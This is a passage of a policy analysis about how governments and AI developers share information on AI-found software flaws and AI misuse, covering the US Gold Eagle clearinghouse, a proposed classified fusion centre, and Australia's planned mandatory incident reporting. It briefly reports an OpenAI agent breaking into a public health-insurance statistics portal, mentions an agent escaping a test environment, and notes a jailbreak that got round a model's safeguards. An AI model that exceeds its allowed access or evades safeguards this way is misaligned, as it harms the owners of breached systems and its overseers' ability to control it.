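Suppose an engineer at a bank uses a frontier model to check a small open-source library that unpacks compressed files and is maintained by two volunteers. The bank uses the library to open documents that customers upload, and a water company has it somewhere in its billing system. The model finds that a malformed file makes the library write past the end of the memory set aside for it, which lets the sender run commands on the bank's server. A flaw like this would go through the stages that officials have described.

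Gold Eagle is first supposed to steer participants towards different code before they look for flaws. Moussouris pointed out that researchers who don't take part will go on scanning whatever they like, and she thought it more realistic to stop government agencies from duplicating one another's scans. An official told The Record that Anthropic's Mythos would be among the models used in the search. The administration has not published who scans what, or how it decides.

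The bank then has to decide whether to tell anyone, and its lawyers may advise against it. In *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, Pape (2026) reported a cybersecurity lawyer's warning that reporting vulnerabilities to Gold Eagle could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits. The main protection is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, whose safe harbour shields a company from liability for information it shares in good faith. According to the law firm K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), the act also exempts shared information from freedom of information requests and protects companies against antitrust claims. These protections are conditional, and the firm warned clients not to assume that a report sent through a university's platform, as some of Gold Eagle's are, counts as sharing with the government.

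The act lapsed in September 2025, and Congress revived it through a series of short extensions. By November, CNA was reporting that it would expire in December. A senior official told The Record in July that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without it. An independent researcher who found the same flaw would have less legal protection. The Justice Department tells prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but that policy does not stop a private lawsuit, and a later administration could withdraw it.

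If the bank reports the flaw anyway, Gold Eagle's software compares the report with others already received. A report that meets CISA's requirements then opens a case in an older system, the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), according to *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026). Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute runs VINCE for coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the software's maker privately and waits to publish while the maker repairs the flaw. Anyone can report through VINCE, in some cases anonymously. Gold Eagle was not open to the public when the law firm McDonald Hopkins described it in *Gold Eagle Initiative*.

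Duplicates are hard to remove because reports of the same flaw can differ. A security company may have reported it only as a crash, for example, without noticing that an attacker could use it to run commands. If the software doesn't connect the two reports, the volunteers receive two cases. But software that matches reports too loosely may merge two different flaws in the same part of the code, leaving one open after everyone believes both are fixed. The volume of reports leaves little time to check matches by hand. Jay Gazlay, CISA's acting head of vulnerability management, said on 28 October that the platform was preparing for hundreds of thousands of cases, with AI sorting what comes in, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Official*. There are no public figures on how many reports have arrived or how often the software gets a match wrong.

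Next, someone has to confirm that the flaw is real. Gazlay wants to see proof before he tells anyone to act, which in this case would mean a file that takes over a test server. The institute told Cybersecurity Dive that automation and AI would analyse and rank the reports before passing them to its human analysts at the CERT Coordination Center. Moussouris said the centre did not have the money for enough analysts, so reports could wait for weeks or months. Dan Lorenc, who runs the security company Chainguard, was less worried about validation, because organisations using Mythos and similar models had become much better at separating real flaws from nonsense. They may both be right, since the queue will not shrink if true reports increase faster than false ones decline.

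A validated flaw can also turn out to be worse than it looked. Gazlay said his team used a frontier model to turn a flaw that could only knock a service offline into one that let an attacker run code remotely. The assessment of the bank's library therefore depends partly on which model the checker used, and may need repeating when a better model appears.

A team of engineers from industry and government then decides how urgent the flaw is. CISA and the CERT Coordination Center already share a method that sorts flaws by urgency without scoring them numerically. Gazlay advises concentrating on systems that face the internet and on flaws that someone has shown can be exploited. He thinks most of the rest "can be safely ignored". By that standard, the bank's upload page comes first, and the water company's billing system can probably wait if outsiders cannot reach it. The government can contribute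 intelligence that the companies lack about which industries hostile states and criminal gangs are trying to break into. But an engineer from a large bank knows little about water companies. The administration has not named the firms that supply engineers, and when K&L Gates wrote in late July, there was no guidance on how the team would set priorities.

The two volunteers will usually write the patch, or at least have to approve it. Officials said the engineers would help fix flaws as well as rank them, and in a briefing reported by CyberScoop, one official promised open-source maintainers every possible support. Gold Eagle cannot give orders to the volunteers or to a large software company. A patch written by an outsider also needs testing, because a change that suits the bank may break the library for other users.

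Once the patch is released, attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw, so operators need to install the patch quickly. Cybersecurity Dive reported that hackers can now use AI to produce a working attack on a newly discovered flaw within minutes. Warning operators before the release would give them more time to prepare, but every additional person who knows about an unpatched flaw could leak it. In July Gold Eagle's administrators were still building a system to pass on vulnerabilities without leaks. It is not public who receives early warnings.

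The bank installs the patch the same night, but the water company may not know it has the library. For this reason, Gazlay wants software vendors to list the components in their products. Even with a list, the company needs staff to install the patch and a time when its systems can go offline. Krell, a security specialist, told Infosecurity Magazine that coordination creates neither the staff nor the downtime (*US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management*). He added that federal agencies were missing mandatory deadlines for flaws on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, which has more than 1,600 entries. A small utility that patches voluntarily is unlikely to do better than agencies that are required to.

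Patching in a hurry is also risky. In November, an internal communications system at the NSA went down while the agency was installing patches for a vulnerability that researchers had found with heavy help from AI. Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) reported that, of several recent American outages, this was the only one anyone had publicly tied to AI. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton made the connection in a television interview, and the NSA has not published an account of what failed. Like Japan's banks, the water company must choose between testing a patch thoroughly and installing it quickly.

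### How Gold Eagle differs from earlier channels

The US government already had ways to exchange information with companies about AI and cyber security. The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative is a CISA programme in which officials and companies plan responses to attacks together. In January 2025 it published an AI playbook, which it developed with the help of two tabletop exercises. The playbook explains what a company should tell CISA about an attack on an AI system or a weakness in one, and what CISA will do with the information. Like Gold Eagle, it is voluntary, but it deals mainly with AI systems as targets, and CISA mostly analyses the information and passes it on. Gold Eagle deals with flaws that AI finds in ordinary software, and its work is supposed to continue until operators have the patch.

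In July 2025 the administration's AI Action Plan proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) to share information on AI security threats across critical infrastructure. The Department of Homeland Security would lead it, working with the Commerce Department's AI testing centre and Cairncross's office. Industry runs most such centres, so a government-led one would have been unusual. It could also have carried reports that Gold Eagle is not built for because they contain no software flaw, such as a developer's report of accounts impersonating bank employees or of its own agent breaking out of a test environment.

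The current state of both channels is unclear. Neither the June order nor the White House's July statement mentions the collaborative, its playbook or the AI-ISAC, and SC Media found that the administration had not explained how Gold Eagle would work with CISA's existing programmes. Alex Stamos, Corridor's chief security officer, told Cybersecurity Dive that the administration should restaff CISA and rebuild its relationships with companies instead of recreating what existed before.

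Stamos also thought the private sector was doing well enough without a government clearinghouse. Several companies and foundations had moved quickly. The Linux Foundation set up Akrites with support from Anthropic and Microsoft, Chainguard launched Athena with partners including Cisco and JPMorgan Chase, and IBM and Red Hat have a scheme called Lightwell. These schemes have engineers and close ties to the people who maintain the code. They lack the government's intelligence on attackers and, in many cases, a reason to spend money on a town's water system. Bob Costello, a former chief information officer of CISA, argued in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that smaller operators and local governments stood to gain a lot from shared information because they cannot find and assess the flaws themselves. That benefit is a better argument for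 Gold Eagle than its promised speed, but it depends on small operators getting help installing fixes as well as information.

Running several schemes at once also makes duplicate reports harder to spot. If the bank reports its flaw to Akrites and a security company reports the same flaw to Gold Eagle, neither scheme will notice the overlap unless the two share information. Lorenc expected some kind of flowchart showing whom to tell and in what order, and said that he and the other organisers hoped to work together and with the government.

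### The president's AI task force

The president's AI task force, which met on 12 November, works on policy and is not known to handle individual flaws. Its members discussed ways to encourage critical sectors to report AI-powered attacks and how infrastructure companies could disclose vulnerabilities without fear of legal consequences, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief and the task force's vice chair, described progress on national standards under which AI developers would report safety incidents.

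This is almost certainly the Super Intelligence Force that Trump announced in October, although Reuters did not use that name and called the members a group of advisers. Michael is one of the four officials Trump chose for the Force, along with Clayton, Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The subjects also fit the Force's remit, which includes engaging with infrastructure providers and industry.

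No published document places Gold Eagle under the Force. Trump ordered the clearinghouse four months before he named the Force's four leaders, and gave the job to the Treasury, which has nobody among them. CISA has nobody among them either, as Geller (2026) pointed out in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*. The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Michael's department helps manage Gold Eagle, so he may well coordinate between the two, though there is no public record of it.

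The work of Gold Eagle and the task force overlaps most on the legal risk that makes the bank's lawyers hesitate over reporting. Gold Eagle needs companies to report, and the task force is discussing how to make reporting legally safe. An executive order cannot give a company lasting immunity from private lawsuits, so the task force would probably have to persuade Congress to renew the 2015 act for more than a few months at a time. Cybersecurity Dive reported that in July the administration was asking for a ten-year renewal.

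### A store of unpatched flaws

A working clearinghouse will hold a list of serious, unrepaired flaws, and few things would be more valuable for a hostile intelligence service to steal. Moussouris asked why a thief would break into more than a thousand open-source projects and software companies when one database held "the bug jackpot".

The size of the jackpot depends on how quickly flaws leave the list. If reports arrive at a steady rate and repairs keep pace, then

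*N = r × t*

where *N* is the average number of unpatched flaws in the store, *r* is the number of valid new ones arriving each week, and *t* is the average number of weeks each one waits for a patch. With 1,000 a week and a wait of two weeks, the store holds 2,000 flaws. If the wait is ten weeks, it holds 10,000. (These figures are invented.) A shortage of analysts therefore makes the store more dangerous as well as slower, and collecting more reports than the engineers can handle would do the same.

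Recent breaches at agencies around Gold Eagle give outsiders some reason to worry. In late November the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network took some of its systems offline after an unauthorised user got into part of them, and the CIA and FBI also suffered recent breaches, according to FedScoop's *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate*. None of these is known to have involved Gold Eagle, and the university runs VINCE separately, but the Treasury's general record is a weak reason for companies to trust the store.

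Supporters of the clearinghouse can reply that large stores of unpatched flaws already exist. Anthropic and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities by May, and every big software company keeps its own private list. Gold Eagle adds another copy, which may be worth the risk if it gets flaws repaired sooner. It could also store less information about each flaw. Storing only cryptographic hashes, like those Anthropic publishes, would not be enough, because two engineers who describe the same flaw in different words will produce unrelated hashes that the software could not match. To find duplicates, Gold Eagle needs at least the affected component and the flaw's location. It could leave the working attack file with whoever made it, and delete the details once most operators have installed the patch. SC Media reported in July that the administration had not specified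 how it would protect sensitive data.

A related objection is that people with authorised access could exploit the flaws themselves. The NSA, which protects American government systems and breaks into foreign ones, was among the agencies that the Treasury had to consult in forming the clearinghouse. It is part of the Department of War, the administration's name for the defence department, which helps to manage the clearinghouse. The department also sponsors the institute that runs VINCE, and K&L Gates noted that such an institute owes its sponsor full disclosure of its affairs. If a foreign ministry used the bank's file-unpacking library on its mail server, an NSA analyst who saw the report could exploit the flaw until the ministry installed the patch, and would have a reason to hope that the patch came late.

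The government has a procedure for this conflict, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, and published its rules in 2017. Officials from several agencies weigh the benefits of telling a software maker about a flaw against those of keeping it secret for intelligence or military use. Neither the June order nor the July statement mentions the process, so a company cannot tell from them whether its report would go through the process, be exempt, or reach the NSA another way.

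The government has good arguments on its side. Gold Eagle's stated purpose is to fix flaws, and the institute's legal status requires it to act independently and in the public interest, which is why companies have been willing to trust it with sensitive material. AI also makes it less useful to keep a flaw secret. If a bank's engineer can find the flaw with a model that many others will soon have, China's agencies can probably find it too and use it against American banks. The harm of hiding it from the software's maker for years would therefore outweigh the benefit.

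But a few extra weeks in the queue might be enough for an agency to get into the ministry's server, and nobody outside could tell deliberate delay from a shortage of analysts. There is no public evidence that this has happened. Moussouris wanted the government to establish a baseline so that people could judge whether Gold Eagle helps. If the administration published how long each flaw took to get from report to patch, companies could also see when a case had stalled without explanation. It could go further and ban in writing any offensive use of what companies submit. Foreign software makers in particular would want that ban before they told Gold Eagle anything.

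## A classified channel between intelligence agencies and developers

Gold Eagle is useful when there is a flaw to repair, but some of the threats that most worry governments involve no faulty software. If a state weapons programme uses a commercial AI model to solve a problem in making a nerve agent, nobody can issue a patch, and the developer may not realise what the questions are for. An intelligence agency might recognise their purpose at once, but what it knows about the programme is secret. Some specialists therefore want a classified channel between agencies and developers.

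The most detailed proposal is in Rebecca Hersman's *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026), which calls for the United States to set up an AI Threat Fusion Center. In intelligence work, "fusion" means combining reports from different sources. Hersman, now at the research organisation GovAI, used to direct the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon's office for countering weapons of mass destruction. She argues that developers design safeguards against theoretical risks because they lack data on what real adversaries are looking for. Intelligence agencies have some of that data, but they cannot see how hostile activity shows up inside the models.

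A made-up example shows what a developer could gain. Suppose its model handles a million conversations a year about toxic chemistry, and ten of them come from a weapons programme. A broad filter that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest would leave reviewers with about 10,000 students, farmers and pharmacists to rule out. If an agency told the company which production step the programme is stuck on, and that its chemists pretend to be asking about pesticides, a narrower filter might catch six of the ten and flag only ten innocent people. A reviewer could read all 16 conversations the same day. The company would still need the broad filter, because the narrow one finds only adversaries the agency already knows about. The agency would also learn what the programme's chemists are struggling with now.

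Hersman was writing just after a dispute between the government and Anthropic, who had no such channel between them. On 12 June the government forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of the same model with added safeguards. It did so because of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, which Anthropic said was narrow. The company restored access on 30 June after reaching an agreement with the government. Hersman compared the episode to a "pickup game" in which both sides invented the rules as they went along, without a shared set of facts. A standing centre might have given them the same test results, though they could still have disagreed about how much risk to accept.

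### Why start with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats

Hersman would start the centre on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, even though Mythos made hacking the urgent subject. Companies already have places to exchange unclassified warnings about cyber attacks, which are common and fairly predictable. Biological attacks are rare, so a developer has few real cases to learn from and no established place to report a suspicion. A question about a virus may come from a vaccine researcher or a weapons programme, and the information that would help tell them apart is often highly classified.

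Hersman also thinks little time is left. CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting in 2025. Most virologists in a survey had not expected a model to beat a top team until after 2030. Hersman concedes that the test measures knowledge, not the ability to make a weapon, which also takes a laboratory, materials and practice. But an intelligence agency can judge better than a developer which of these a particular weapons programme lacks, so the gap between knowledge and weapon is a reason to share intelligence.

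Companies and officials have sometimes worked together without a centre. In October 2025, Microsoft researchers showed that AI protein design tools could alter toxins such as ricin so that the screening software used by DNA synthesis companies missed them. Microsoft worked with industry and government on patches, although CNAS noted that some were still incomplete at the start of November. The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Department of Energy, has also helped Anthropic assess its models for nuclear risks since early 2024. These are good precedents, but a developer outside such an arrangement doesn't benefit from it and has to negotiate its own.

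### How the centre would work

Companies would give the centre patterns in the behaviour of suspicious users, high-risk prompts and the model's answers, findings about what a model can do, and evidence that foreign actors are targeting or misusing it. They could also ask whether a piece of research is too dangerous to publish. They would withhold proprietary information and any logs that identify users. In return, the government would supply intelligence to help companies decide how strict their safeguards should be and design classifiers that screen prompts and answers. The centre's analysts would combine information from both sides, run classified tests of frontier models and pass on warnings in a crisis.

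Keeping identifiable logs out is difficult because the text of a prompt can identify its user. A chemist's prompt may mention her employer, or describe an experiment that only one laboratory is running. Somebody at the company would have to remove such details before sending the prompt, and might remove the one that would have let an analyst work out who was asking. Hersman does not say who would make that judgement or how anyone would check it.

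Company employees need security clearances to see secret material, and the government grants these only after a background check. Hersman expects clearances for private-sector staff to remain slow to obtain and limited to US citizens, so she would build the centre around a small core of cleared experts. If someone else needed to know a secret, an official could give them a one-time briefing, known as a read-on. The most sensitive subjects would have separate compartments, so clearance for one would not automatically give access to another.

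Most people at the company would see only the part of a classified report below the tear line, which may go to people with a lower clearance or none. In the nerve agent example, the text above the line might say that a source in a named laboratory has seen its chemists using the model through accounts in a third country. The text below it might say only that a state programme is asking about a certain production step and pretending to be interested in pesticides. An engineer could use the second text to adjust the filter without endangering the source, but she would have to take the report on trust because the details she would need to judge its reliability are above the line. Officials would lower the classification of reports as they aged, so the company could later check some of what it had been told.

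Some of the work would have to stay inside a secure building. If an evaluator asks a model classified questions about a weapon, the answers may also be classified, so the centre would need its own secure computers as well as secure rooms and communications. The company could still receive a score, or a general description of where its safeguards failed. This is probably the easiest part of the plan to defend, because the testers can tell a company whether its model is dangerous without revealing what they know about the weapon.

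Companies and government would run the centre jointly, which Hersman hopes would keep information moving in both directions. She models its legal powers and oversight on the National Counterterrorism Center, which combines intelligence from different agencies under rules that protect information about Americans. That center is a good precedent for the secure building and the privacy rules, but because it is a government body, it offers little guidance on how to share control with companies that compete with one another and sell to the agencies involved.

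Hersman also wants to separate the centre from law enforcement. Authorities could not use the shared data for punitive action, and the centre would take no part in foreign intelligence collection or domestic policing. Companies would otherwise be wary of sharing information that could be used against them. It is less clear how the separation would apply to users. If a report suggests that somebody in Ohio is trying to make a toxin, the FBI needs to hear about it, and Hersman wants agencies to respond rapidly to misuse. To avoid shielding such a user, the company might have to tell the FBI separately, or the centre's charter might need an exception for immediate danger.

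### Where the other proposals differ

Hersman cites three earlier think-tank papers in support. All three recommend that the government share more of what it knows, but their proposals for who should run the exchange differ from hers and from one another.

*After Mythos*, a memo by Rosen and Covino for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence run the channel. The office already collects classified threat intelligence, and it would work with CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, which is better placed to hear from companies and outside evaluators. The office would then send warnings at suitable levels of classification to industry and to the chief AI officers of federal agencies. This plan requires no new institution and gives companies no share in running the hub. The memo also proposes a separate exchange among the major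 model and cloud providers to deal with AI agents that carry out hacking. It recommends that CAISI test models that companies use only internally, because these are often more capable than any on sale.

*Beyond Corporate Promises*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), makes a more modest proposal. It relies on existing bodies, such as CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, and treats a dedicated AI-ISAC as a more ambitious option. It puts more emphasis than Hersman does on the danger that China will steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It also points out that when intelligence is too sensitive to share, agencies can still teach companies what they have learned from running secure facilities. That advice would reach engineers without clearances.

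CNAS worries more about what developers withhold, and mentions one that reportedly received legal advice not to help the government with CBRN tests. It wants CAISI to lead, with a budget of $59.2 million a year, and a plan for mandatory sharing in case voluntary sharing breaks down. It also worries that officials who follow strict "need-to-know" rules may share too little within government. The 9/11 Commission concluded that American agencies had the intelligence they needed to anticipate the attacks, but had kept it in separate places. A fusion centre could solve that problem by bringing the right people together, but it could also become another place that fails to pass information on.

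CAISI has since lost standing, which weakens the plans that depend on it, while the Director of National Intelligence has gained influence as head of the Super Intelligence Force. Rosen and Covino's plan therefore looks the easiest to adopt, although there is no public sign that the director's office has taken on the role. Hersman explains better than the others how people would handle secrets day to day, but she doesn't say which department should house the centre, a question agencies often fight over hardest.

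### What the June memorandum asked for

Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security on 5 June, three days after the order that created Gold Eagle. Its main purpose is to give soldiers and intelligence officers access to AI. GovExec (2026) reported that the memorandum calls for "deep, proactive" relationships with AI companies so that national security staff can use the latest models sooner.

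One paragraph of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) comes closer to a classified channel. It gave the secretaries of war and energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the director of the NSA 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" companies. These may include sharing threat intelligence, joint red-team exercises, help with vetting personnel and better security for data centres. The officials are to work through the NSA's AI Security Center, as Rosen and Covino had suggested. According to Insurance Journal (2023), General Paul Nakasone, then the NSA's director, announced the centre in 2023 as part of a larger office that already worked with private industry to protect defence companies from China and Russia. The NSA therefore has staff who are used to working with companies, though mostly on attacks against the companies' own networks.

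The partnerships also have a narrower aim than Hersman's. They are meant to protect American models from theft and malicious distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of a better one. The paragraph does not mention people who misuse a model to make a weapon. Hersman acknowledged that the memorandum did not order a fusion centre, but urged the agencies to include one in their response.

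The 120 days ended on 3 October, and no partnership formed under this paragraph is publicly known. The agencies may have signed agreements in secret, and the memorandum provides for a classified annex. The visible changes are in how the agencies organise themselves. ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (2026) described an NSA plan to begin setting up new mission centres in October, including one for AI, and to have them fully working in January 2027. The CIA has opened an Office of Corporate Partnerships as a single point of contact, and the office has dealt with Amazon, Google, Dell and SpaceX. This may help companies know whom to call, but so far the emphasis is on what the agencies can obtain from industry.

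### Channels that already exist

South Korea put its intelligence service near the centre of its arrangements for AI threats before Mythos appeared. *Presidential office opens consultative group on AI threats* (Seo, 2025) reported that the president's Office of National Security first convened the group on 28 March 2025. Wang Yun-jong, a deputy national security adviser, chaired the meeting of senior officials from seven agencies, including the National Intelligence Service and the ministries of science, defence, foreign affairs and the interior. He named misuse and the loss of human control over AI among the risks.

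A working group was to follow, with the National Intelligence Service as its secretariat and "opportunities" for academics and companies to take part. The government named no companies at the launch, and neither the group's membership nor its results are public. The group's design also breaks one of Hersman's rules, because an intelligence service organises the exchange. This may speed up the sharing of secrets, since the secretariat already holds them, but companies have to assume that the service will keep whatever they tell it.

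Singapore decided in October 2025 to share classified threat intelligence with the owners of selected critical infrastructure, in sectors such as telecommunications, energy and finance. AsiaOne reported that the government had traditionally kept such material to itself. K Shanmugam, the coordinating minister for national security, argued that most of these owners are private companies whose job is to supply water or power, yet they face state-backed attackers. The government will also hunt for intruders with some of the owners and run simulated attacks.

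Singapore's scheme serves operators rather than developers, so it will not help Anthropic or Google recognise a user working on chemical weapons. It shows that a government can relax a long-standing secrecy rule for companies it has chosen. But an operator is an easier partner for an intelligence agency than a developer, because it mainly needs to know who is attacking and how, and it does not have to protect foreign customers' conversations.

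The developers have built a channel of their own through the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* agreement, which its members signed in March 2025. It covers weaknesses in frontier models (such as jailbreaks), attempts to break into or manipulate the models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, including help with CBRN weapons. The Forum's *Progress Update*, published in February 2026, reports that members had shared information of all three kinds, including collections of jailbreaks. Members also used the channel to prepare test data and guidance on how models should answer prompts about biology and cyber security that have both legitimate and dangerous uses. The Forum gives no figures for how much each company contributed, and nobody outside it has checked its account.

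The Forum's members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI and the Chinese developers are not members. The Forum planned to try sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies, and to build more channels to governments "as needed". Its director, Chris Meserole, told a House subcommittee on 4 June that strengthening existing channels would be quicker and more effective than creating new institutions (*The AI Security Landscape*, 2026). He also wanted the channels to carry a few meaningful warnings instead of a mass of technical detail.

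Meserole was speaking about cyber threats in particular, six weeks before Hersman's article appeared. He is right that people share more readily with those they already trust. If one company discovers a new jailbreak, the Forum can warn the other five without involving a spy agency. But it has no classified intelligence to give them, so if all six are puzzled by the same pattern of questions, it cannot tell them whether a weapons programme is behind it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides for a NIST workshop, warned against designing exchanges that inadvertently trigger an obligation to report an incident. A developer would probably insist on protection against this before telling a fusion centre anything.

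### Too few cleared people

A fusion centre would have to recruit in a field where the government is already short of staff. LawAI's *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025), based partly on interviews with practitioners, concluded that most of the expertise needed in an AI-related security crisis is outside government. Pay is one reason. CNAS found that the best-paid post under NIST's AI evaluation budget for 2025 paid $164,000, while OpenAI was offering $200,000 to $370,000, plus shares, for similar work.

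Hersman proposes that companies lend staff and share the costs. She suggests rotations, liaison posts and part-time service like that of the National Guard. LawAI recommends faster security clearances and a reserve of experts who already hold them. The June memorandum directed officials to begin setting up a reserve of this kind within the same 120 days. Reservists would help in an emergency but would be less useful for reading suspicious prompts every week. Lending specialists to the centre would also leave companies with fewer people to turn its warnings into better safeguards.

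Citizenship is a harder problem to solve with money. The person who knows most about a company's biology filter may be a Canadian or Indian national, and under Hersman's plan she would not get a clearance. An American colleague with a clearance could tell her what to change but not why, so she would be less able to notice if the change was a mistake. To avoid this, a company might start choosing its safety staff by citizenship. Hersman rejects a fully international centre as too slow to negotiate, and suggests a network of national bodies that could later include the other Five Eyes countries, which might eventually help Canadian staff but not Indian staff.

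These limits are a stronger reason to keep the centre small than to go without one. A few cleared specialists at each of the leading developers might be enough to handle warnings about biological and nuclear weapons, where real cases are rare. They could not handle the number of software flaws that Gold Eagle expects.

### What outsiders could check

Intelligence can be wrong, and people outside the centre would have little chance of finding out. If a mistaken report led a developer to tighten its biology filter, the model would refuse ordinary questions from vaccine researchers, who would not learn why. The government could also cite a secret finding to force a model off the market, as it did with Mythos and Fable in June, and the public would have even less information than it had then. CSET accepts that a government may want to be vague about frontier capabilities for a time, but warns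 that too much secrecy could cause mistrust abroad. It also says that openness about capabilities lets civil society respond to them.

A recent case suggests that some sensitive findings don't need a classified channel. In early December the NSA told agencies that run national security systems to strengthen their defences because of frontier AI companies' discoveries about encryption, the scrambling of data that protects most of the internet. That week, Anthropic had announced that it had found a method quantum computers could use against encryption designed to resist them. According to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, the NSA and two other government offices said recent advances did not pose an immediate and widespread threat, and several companies publicly offered to help with the upgrade.

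Openness made sense there because every bank and ministry that uses encryption needs to know it must upgrade. Telling only the NSA would also have raised the same suspicion of deliberate delay as Gold Eagle's store of flaws. Publishing a report about one country's nerve agent programme would mostly help the programme's chemists to hide, and few people besides AI developers could act on it. The centre could reasonably handle only cases like the nerve agent report and send the rest to public bodies.

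Congress could provide some of the missing scrutiny. CNAS proposed quarterly reports to Congress on AI and national security, partly classified, with public versions. The centre could publish how many warnings it had sent, how many had led a company to change a safeguard and how many had turned out to be wrong, without describing any of them. Those figures would show whether the secrecy was producing any benefit, though they would not let a biologist contest a particular refusal.

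### Companies drawn into intelligence work

Developers have customers all over the world who enter confidential information into their products. A German hospital may still worry if an American developer passes only "threat-relevant" prompts, without names, to a centre staffed partly by the CIA. Hersman's ban on foreign intelligence collection is meant to prevent the centre from being used to spy on users, but an analyst who sees an interesting pattern there will be tempted to ask a colleague at the NSA to look into it, and the company would have no way of knowing.

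Some users would leave for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer seeing the prompts. A careful weapons programme would already be using them. The centre could therefore see misuse only of models that companies host themselves, and it would see less of that if the arrangement frightened users away. This is a good reason for the companies to publish what kinds of information they hand over, even if they cannot publish the information itself.

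Companies may also not be entirely free to refuse to take part. The June memorandum describes its partnerships as voluntary, but it also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, as far as the law allows. One of those policies is that companies must not be able to switch off or alter an AI system the military depends on without the government's approval. Agencies may grant exceptions of up to a year, and the White House lists threat intelligence sharing among the possible grounds. Officials evidently foresaw that they might need information from a developer whose contracts they would otherwise cancel. Such a developer would have a strong commercial reason to keep sharing, whatever it thought of the terms.

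## Legal duties to report and a regulator to enforce them

Gold Eagle cannot make a developer report a flaw, and Hersman's fusion center would receive only the prompts that companies chose to send. People who favour legal duties think this makes any voluntary group a poor foundation. A developer whose agent has caused damage may keep quiet for fear of losing customers or being sued, and the other members would not know to ask about the incident. On this view, a legislature should decide what companies must report and how soon, and a regulator should penalise those that fail to report.

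The Australian government moved towards this view after learning that an OpenAI agent had got into a public portal for health insurance statistics. Anthony Albanese disclosed the incident in New York in September (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026). California's legislators had passed SB 53 a year earlier, a law that requires developers to report certain incidents. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) called the AI Security Institute's work invaluable but pointed out that it depends on voluntary cooperation. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that companies will disclose incidents, or act when the institute thinks a model is less safe than they do.

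At hearings in the Australian parliament in October, OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the idea of a law requiring them to report breaches by their AI agents, and acknowledged that for now they decide whether to do so, according to the Saudi newspaper Okaz.

### What Australia has decided

Albanese's department, PM&C, led a rapid review with the country's cyber and AI safety agencies. Under PM&C's *Terms of Reference*, the reviewers were to assess whether existing laws and ways of sharing information were good enough for a cyber incident involving AI. They were to look at who must report what and to whom, what AI companies owe the government during an incident, and whether current offences and penalties are effective deterrents. They were also to consider how people should report software flaws that AI finds, the kind of information a clearinghouse handles.

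On 10 November, less than seven weeks after publishing those terms, the government released 18 recommendations and accepted all of them. It did not release the findings or the report, so outsiders cannot check what the reviewers learned about why the warning came late. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes some of the recommendations, and their wording is more cautious than many headlines suggested. The third is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", so accepting it commits the government only to considering such a requirement. The reporting would cover hacking by agents and misaligned behaviour, in which a model acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it.

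Albanese and three other ministers announced a firmer commitment the same day. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), the government will legislate mandatory protections for every frontier AI company wishing to operate in Australia. Companies would have to notify the government rapidly of incidents and let independent evaluators examine their models. They would also have to identify and manage serious risks, publish safety frameworks, respond to new standards, and maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment. The last duty matters because the OpenAI model in the portal incident was not on sale, so a law that applied only to released products would not have covered it.

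A new regulator would enforce the rules with "significant penalties", and the Australian AI Safety Institute would supply technical expertise. The government plans to introduce the bill in 2027. Until parliament passes it, a developer whose agent breaks into an Australian system has no duty under the new scheme to tell the government, just as OpenAI had none in June.

### What it is still considering

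The ministers did not say which companies or models the law would cover, how large the penalties would be or when the rules would begin. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reported that national AI standards due by the end of 2026 would specify how companies must notify the government, but that the length of the reporting period was unclear.

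The government is also studying criminal penalties. Under the eighth recommendation, officials would consider punishing egregious breaches of the new rules and creating a "failure to prevent" offence. A company could commit this offence if a model it developed caused harm and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Prosecutors would not need to show that anyone at the company intended the agent to break in, a requirement that makes ordinary hacking laws difficult to apply to agents. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke didn't want companies to be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". But courts would have to decide which steps are reasonable when developers are often surprised by their own technology.

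A new offence could also make companies more reluctant to report, because a prompt and honest notice would give prosecutors their first evidence. The fourth recommendation, that the government explore protections for those who report incidents and near misses on time, is meant to address this. It mentions Australia's "limited use" rules, which restrict what the authorities may do with information a company gives them about a cyber incident.

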